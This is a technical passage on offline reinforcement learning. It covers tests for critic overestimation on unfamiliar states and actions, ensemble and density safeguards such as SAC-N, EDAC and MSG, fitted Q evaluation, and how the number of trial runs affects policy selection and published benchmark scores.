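If there is no earlier success to compare with, the recorded returns can serve as a reference. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compared the critic's average estimate at the start of an episode with the average discounted return in the data, which was −1.36. It evaluated each training run at the point where these two values were closest. But a policy better than the recorded one should have a higher value, so this rule could reject the best result. The comparison is more useful for catching gross errors, such as an estimate of 50.

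The ceiling test misses every false value below the ceiling, and a critic with a built-in ceiling always passes it. For such a critic, engineers can instead count how many unfamiliar states get values near the maximum. If a fifth of those states score above 0.95 in a task where few recorded states do, the critic probably can't distinguish them from the goal.

### Looking for high values in unfamiliar states

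The next test uses a density model to check whether unfamiliar states get high values:

1. Take states from held-out episodes and add noise of several sizes. If there is a learned simulator, also collect the states that the policy reaches in it.
2. Compute the density score and V for every state.
3. Plot V against the density score, and mark the percentile threshold that separates familiar states from unfamiliar ones.
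4. Inspect the unfamiliar states whose values are higher than those of nearly all familiar states.

A high value for an unfamiliar state may be correct, since the state might be a shortcut. If a trusted simulator can start from that state, running the policy from there will help show whether the value is right. Noise can also create impossible states, such as one with a kettle halfway inside the counter, and the values of those states don't matter.

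Random noise often misses narrow peaks. If a false peak covers one in 10,000 of the perturbed states, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time, but an agent that seeks high values might still find it. Engineers should also start from familiar states, follow the gradient of V uphill in small steps, and add the resulting states to the plot. This search is closer to what the agent does, although it can reach states that no action could produce.

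The plot also depends on the density model's accuracy. If the model wrongly rates a state as familiar, a false peak there will appear among the familiar states and be easy to miss.

### Checking the highest-rated actions

Engineers can search for the action that a Q-function rates highest in each recorded state, with no constraint on the policy, and compare it with the recorded actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* found in its tests that these highest-rated actions lay close to the limits of the action range, even with layer normalisation.

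The size of the overestimate matters as well as its location. Engineers should also compare the critic's value for the chosen action with its highest value for a recorded action. In a task where the best outcome is worth 1, a difference of 0.01 may be harmless, but a difference of 5 can't be right.

Extreme actions are sometimes correct, as when a car has to brake as hard as it can. Checking only for extreme actions would also miss a false peak between two groups of recorded actions, because the peak would lie well inside the limits. The test covers only recorded states, and it doesn't apply to V(s), which has no action input.

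### Comparing predicted and actual returns

If trial runs are allowed, the most direct test is to compare V at the start of each run with the discounted return that follows. D4RL scores can't be used for this because they are undiscounted.

The number of runs limits the precision of the average return. If a policy succeeds half the time and success is worth 1, the standard error is about 0.16 after 10 runs and 0.05 after 100. Stopping each run after 200 steps also leaves out later rewards, which could be worth up to 13% of the maximum value at γ = 0.99.

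The comparison should also cover later states in each run, because overestimates and underestimates at the start can cancel out in the average. But it doesn't measure errors in states the policy didn't visit. Even if 100 normal runs never came near a false peak in the value estimates, the agent could still move toward it after someone bumps the robot, so some runs should begin in unusual states or include disturbances.

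A critic's prediction can differ from the return even when the critic is right. Some critics estimate the value of the best policy, which exceeds the return of a policy that chooses poor actions.

### Policy errors on new states

Park and colleagues measured policy errors separately, as the squared distance between the policy's action and an expert's. They computed this error on three sets of states:

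- states in the 95% of recorded episodes used for training
- states in the other 5%, held out for validation
- states that the policy reached when it ran.

Agents trained with implicit Q-learning (IQL) then continued learning online in six D4RL tasks. In many of the tasks, the error fell only on states that the policy reached. The training and validation errors often stayed flat, even as performance improved. The error on reached states was also the best predictor of performance. Held-out episodes can therefore mislead about how a new policy will perform, because they contain states that the behaviour policy visited rather than those the new policy visits.

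This measure requires an expert to compare with, which most engineers don't have. It can also mislead when several actions are equally good. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, choosing the opposite side from the expert counts as a large error.

One remedy is to collect broader data. Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions in a maze task and a pen-twirling task. The noisier datasets contained worse actions but covered more states, and policies trained on them generally performed better. Park and colleagues recommend prioritizing coverage over the quality of the recorded actions, especially around states a good policy is likely to visit.

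Changing how the state is represented can also help. In one maze, replacing the robot's two position coordinates with 64 smooth functions of them made an imitation policy perform much better, even though the functions contained the same information and the policy's training and validation errors hardly changed.

They also improved policies at test time by adjusting each action in the direction that increases Q:

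a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s,a)

If Q rises by 0.5 per unit of action and β is 0.3, the action changes by 0.15. This one-line adjustment improved on plain IQL in many of the eight tasks, often by a large margin. A related method that keeps training the policy on the states it visits while leaving Q fixed did too.

The step size β varied from 0.0003 in the kitchen environment to 1 on two locomotion tasks. Choosing β is difficult partly because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 1,000, as PARS sometimes does, also multiplies the gradient by 1,000, so β would have to be 1,000 times smaller to have the same effect.

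### The cost of lowering every unfamiliar value

The gains from following the value gradient suggest that a critic can contain useful information about states where the policy does badly. A safeguard that assigns the same low value to every unfamiliar state removes this information. If V is 0 everywhere outside the data, an agent pushed well outside it has no gradient to follow back.

In the PARS tests, however, maximising Q without a constraint led to extreme actions. The two findings are compatible because Park and colleagues took only small steps from actions that a trained policy had already chosen. A critic's slope can be right near a familiar action and wrong farther away. It therefore makes sense for a safeguard to become stricter as the estimates become less certain, instead of treating all unfamiliar inputs alike.

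### Ensembles of critics

An ensemble of critics, like the one in RAVL, does this without a density model because its critics tend to disagree more where they have less data. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) describes SAC-N, which increases the number of critics in soft actor-critic from 2 to N and uses the lowest estimate both in the Bellman targets and to train the policy.

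If the critics' estimates for an action follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is approximately

m − kσ, where k = Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1))

Here π is the number 3.14, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula gives k = 0.6 for 2 critics, 1.6 for 10 and 3.0 for 500, so going from 10 critics to 500 less than doubles the penalty. Reaching k = 4 by taking the minimum would require about 19,000 critics. An engineer who wants a stronger penalty can instead compute the mean and standard deviation of a small ensemble and choose k directly.

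SAC-N's penalty was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones throughout training on a half-cheetah dataset. But critics can also give the same wrong value just outside the data. Suppose two critics both give a recorded action a value of 1. If both have a slope of 0.5, they both give 1.5 for an action one unit away, so taking the minimum offers no protection. If their slopes are 0.5 and −0.5, the minimum is 0.5.

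An and colleagues therefore developed EDAC, which adds a training term that makes the critics' slopes at recorded actions differ. On the hopper, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics to reach its reported scores on some datasets, while EDAC needed fewer than 50. Over 18 locomotion datasets, SAC-N averaged 84.5, EDAC 85.2 and conservative Q-learning (CQL) 73.7. SAC-N and EDAC also chose a wider range of actions than CQL, so some actions that CQL avoided were probably good.

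The results are very different on other tasks. In *CORL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) ran ten methods on D4RL using a common set of implementations. The table shows average final scores over four training runs.

| Method | 9 locomotion datasets | 6 AntMaze datasets | 12 robotic-hand datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | 83.5 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| EDAC | 92.9 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| ReBRAC | 89.7 | 78.4 | 59.4 |
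| IQL | 81.6 | 57.2 | 53.4 |
| Imitation | 50.4 | 17.2 | 48.2 |

EDAC was the best method for locomotion, but neither ensemble method reached the goal in AntMaze. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) also reports failing to get a score above zero there with either one. The paper introduces SAC-RND, which penalises unfamiliar actions using the error of a single network trained to copy another network with fixed random weights. SAC-RND did about as well in AntMaze as the best ensemble methods apart from those two.

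### Why the minimum fails in AntMaze

*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) attributes the failure to shared targets. In SAC-N and EDAC, every critic trains towards the same target, which already includes the penalty. The paper's alternative, MSG, computes each critic's target from that critic's own estimates. It subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the critics' estimates only when training the policy.

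Shared targets can be too pessimistic over many steps. Suppose each step adds an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each critic, and γ is 0.99. Subtracting one standard deviation at every step lowers the value by about

0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1

which would cancel the only reward in AntMaze. With separate targets, the unrelated errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their total is only

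0.01 / √(1 − 0.99²) = 0.07

Real errors at neighbouring states are related, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

Shared targets can also produce a bonus instead of a penalty. For example, a penalty that lowers the target for one state by 1 may raise the network's estimate for another by 0.3. Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems and found such bonuses in 221 of them. Separate targets prevent this because the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation at the end. But this only guarantees a result below the ensemble's average, which can be far too high.

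The AntMaze experiments support this explanation. With 64 critics, MSG scored about 89 on the two medium-maze datasets and 72 on the two large-maze datasets. Versions with shared targets failed completely, although they differed from MSG by only two lines of code. These results use the best settings for each dataset. In the PARS comparison, MSG scored close to zero on the largest maze.

MSG can also combine its ensemble with a CQL-like penalty on unseen actions. Its best setting with 64 critics included this penalty on five of the six AntMaze datasets. Ghasemipour and colleagues found the penalty necessary where the data contained only expert behaviour, and where small errors quickly made a robot fall. If all the recorded actions are good, the critics have no examples showing that other actions are worse.

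### What an ensemble costs

A graphics card can run many small critic networks in parallel. An and colleagues found that 1,000 training steps on the hopper task took 21 seconds with ordinary soft actor-critic, 31 with EDAC, 38 with CQL and 44 with 500 critics. Using 500 critics raised memory use from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes.

Using fewer critics doesn't always save time or memory. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) reports that EDAC with 10 critics used slightly more of both than SAC-N with 50. The paper's method, LB-SAC, uses larger training batches instead of more critics and reached good locomotion scores faster than either EDAC or SAC-N.

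An ensemble needs more compute as its networks get larger. In tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues, MSG with 4 critics ran at 64% of the speed of a single critic, and with 64 critics it ran at 11%. Critics that shared most of their layers ran at 88% with 64 outputs, but the ensembles that needed less compute failed at most settings in AntMaze. Separate critics for a large image network could therefore need too much compute, and sharing layers isn't yet a reliable substitute.

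Ensembles are also weak on small datasets. The human demonstrations of pen twirling contain only 5,000 transitions. On that task, An and colleagues reported 52.1 for EDAC, 9.5 for SAC-N and 25.8 for imitation. In the CORL tests, the ranking of EDAC and imitation was reversed, with EDAC scoring 5.1 and imitation 71.0. An engineer with so little data should run an imitation baseline before building an ensemble.

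### Setting the strength without trial runs

Setting a density threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-out episodes controls the rate of false alarms. A penalty's strength is harder to set, but for a finished value function V(s), the plot of values against density gives a starting point. If unfamiliar states have values up to 3 and the familiar states along a good route have values around 0.6, the penalty has to exceed the difference, 2.4. A much larger penalty would add little protection against these high values and would heavily penalize brief, harmless excursions into unfamiliar states.

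A penalty that applies during training changes the critic, so the engineer has to retrain for each setting. Published values are a poor guide because they vary widely. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024), which extends SAC-RND's approach, used penalty weights from 0.001 to 15. For the hopper alone, the weight was 1 on the random dataset and 15 on the medium one.

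The remaining problem is to choose among the trained policies. The usual method is fitted Q evaluation (FQE). It trains a new critic for one fixed policy π, using the targets

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The engineer averages the new critic's estimates over the starting states and picks the policy with the highest average. FQE doesn't maximise over actions, so it avoids one source of overestimation. But if π chooses unseen actions, the new critic still has to estimate their values without data.

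*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that FQE could rank policies well on the tasks it studied, particularly when the training method kept the policies close to the behaviour policy. It tested this only in simulation, didn't investigate how much data FQE needs, and left open how to choose FQE's own settings. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) considered 24 configurations of FQE and selected different ones for different environments.

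Other ways to rank policies have drawbacks too:

- Importance sampling reweights the recorded returns by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions. As *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, its variance can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of 50 recorded actions, that episode gets a weight of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.
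- The original critic's average value requires no extra training. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) found that it separated good policies from bad ones for a system that holds buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. But on a task where some critics overestimate badly, the same rule would select the worst of them.
- TOReL, from *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tunes settings without any trial runs and worked particularly well with ReBRAC. Tuning ReBRAC by trial runs needed many episodes to find good settings reliably.

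There may be no general solution. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) considers the apparently simpler problem of choosing which of a few functions is closest to a policy's true Q-function. Even with good data coverage, this is difficult without further assumptions. If FQE is used to choose, its own settings must be chosen too, and any other evaluation method used to choose those would have the same problem.

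A reasonable procedure is therefore to rule out clear failures first, and to trust a ranking only if it is stable:

1. Train policies at several penalty strengths, plus one that only imitates the data.
2. Discard critics that fail the tests of value range, unfamiliar states or highest-rated actions. Also discard policies that barely move in a learned simulator, as happened with the Lyapunov density model at its strictest threshold.
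3. Rank the remaining policies with FQE, using several of its configurations.
4. Prefer a policy that ranks well under all of them, and use any available trial runs to compare the best few.

The evidence supports the individual steps better than the whole procedure, and a policy can pass every check and still fail in the real environment.

### How many trial runs published scores assume

Published scores usually come from settings chosen with many trial runs. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that papers often don't report this tuning, and that the reported scores typically assume an unlimited number of runs.

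They measured how performance depends on the number of trial episodes. They trained 20 policies with each method, using random settings from its published ranges, and repeatedly drew eight of these policies. An automatic procedure then ran one episode at a time, choosing which policy to try next. After each episode, they recorded the true average return of the policy that looked best so far.

No method was consistently best across the nine datasets. ReBRAC led at some number of episodes on five of them, and IQL did on four. Outside the locomotion tasks, the three model-based methods never ranked above sixth out of ten and did not beat imitation.

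At first, running more trial episodes sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. Some ReBRAC policies for the hopper had a mediocre average return but occasionally scored higher than the most reliable policies ever did. Suppose a reliable policy always scores 80, while five others score 100 in 30% of episodes and 20 in the rest, for an average of 44. After one episode each, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five scores higher than the reliable policy. An engineer who can run only a few episodes should therefore test the leading candidates again before choosing one.

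For *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets and tested each policy on 100 episodes. On continuous control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, or 2,500 to 5,000 test episodes. If an episode takes a minute on a real robot, that is about 42 to 83 hours of continuous operation for one method on one dataset.

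In 92% of method-dataset combinations, the choice of settings affected scores more than the random seed did. Among the best quarter of settings, the two mattered about equally. Running one setting with many seeds therefore shows how much its results vary, but not whether the setting is good.

Their results are also a reason not to choose a safeguard by its benchmark average. After tuning, IQL overtook batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), and imitation rose to the middle of the continuous control rankings. CQL came last in those rankings but third on Atari. IQL did best on data from trained agents and BCQ on data from scripted controllers, while the best method on human demonstrations imitated short sequences of actions and used no value function. Rankings on one kind of data predicted rankings on another poorly, and less well than when the datasets were split into random groups of the same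 size.

Engineers should therefore give more weight to results on data from sources similar to their own. Omi and colleagues also derived default settings that transfer across datasets, which should be a better starting point than settings tuned for a single benchmark task.

### Choosing for a particular task

The table suggests where to start. A task may fit several rows, such as one with few data and a known maximum value.

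| Situation | Safeguard to try first | Reason | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few data | Layer normalisation in every critic layer, with a strong imitation term | Normalisation prevented divergence on small datasets, and imitation needs no values for unseen actions | The policy copies poor behaviour and stays mediocre |
| Low-dimensional state | Density model of all the relevant variables, with a percentile threshold | Likelihoods work better on short lists of numbers than on images, and the false-alarm rate is measurable | The model leaves out an important variable, or blocks a good shortcut |
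| Images | Ensemble disagreement about predicted transitions, or a density model of learned features | Models of raw pixels can give unfamiliar images high likelihoods | The features leave out the hazard, or the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction |
| Known maximum value | Output with a built-in ceiling, such as a categorical head | It rules out impossible values at little cost | A dead end gets a false value just below the ceiling |
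| Long horizon | Layer normalisation with a policy constraint, plus a look-ahead density constraint if the agent could get trapped | Small errors accumulate, and familiar actions can lead to unfamiliar places | The constraint stops the agent from moving, or discounting hides a distant danger |
| Later online training | Layer normalisation and a small ensemble, with only a light penalty | The agent can correct overestimates by acting, and strong penalties discourage useful exploration | The agent tries a dangerous action before correcting its value |

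The last row assumes that the critic keeps learning online. If V stays fixed and serves only as a bonus, as in the kitchen, it needs a density limit or a ceiling instead. PARS, whose critics keep learning online, takes their minimum when training the policy offline but averages a subset of them online to avoid discouraging exploration.

Researchers have tested several combinations of these safeguards:

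- PARS adds an imitation term and a small ensemble to its three main components.
- ReBRAC combines layer normalisation with penalties for departing from the recorded actions, and also works with a categorical head.
- MSG combines separately trained critics with a penalty on unseen actions.
- GORMPO's density penalty gave mixed results when added to MOBILE's uncertainty penalty.

There is much less evidence for other promising combinations. In their kitchen experiments, Chang and colleagues tested a density model and a value network with a ceiling separately, but didn't combine them. In combination, the ceiling would limit the damage from any unfamiliar state the density model accepted, while the density model could reject dead ends with estimated values below the ceiling. An engineer who tries this should also test each safeguard alone, since the second may add caution without removing any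 errors the first missed.
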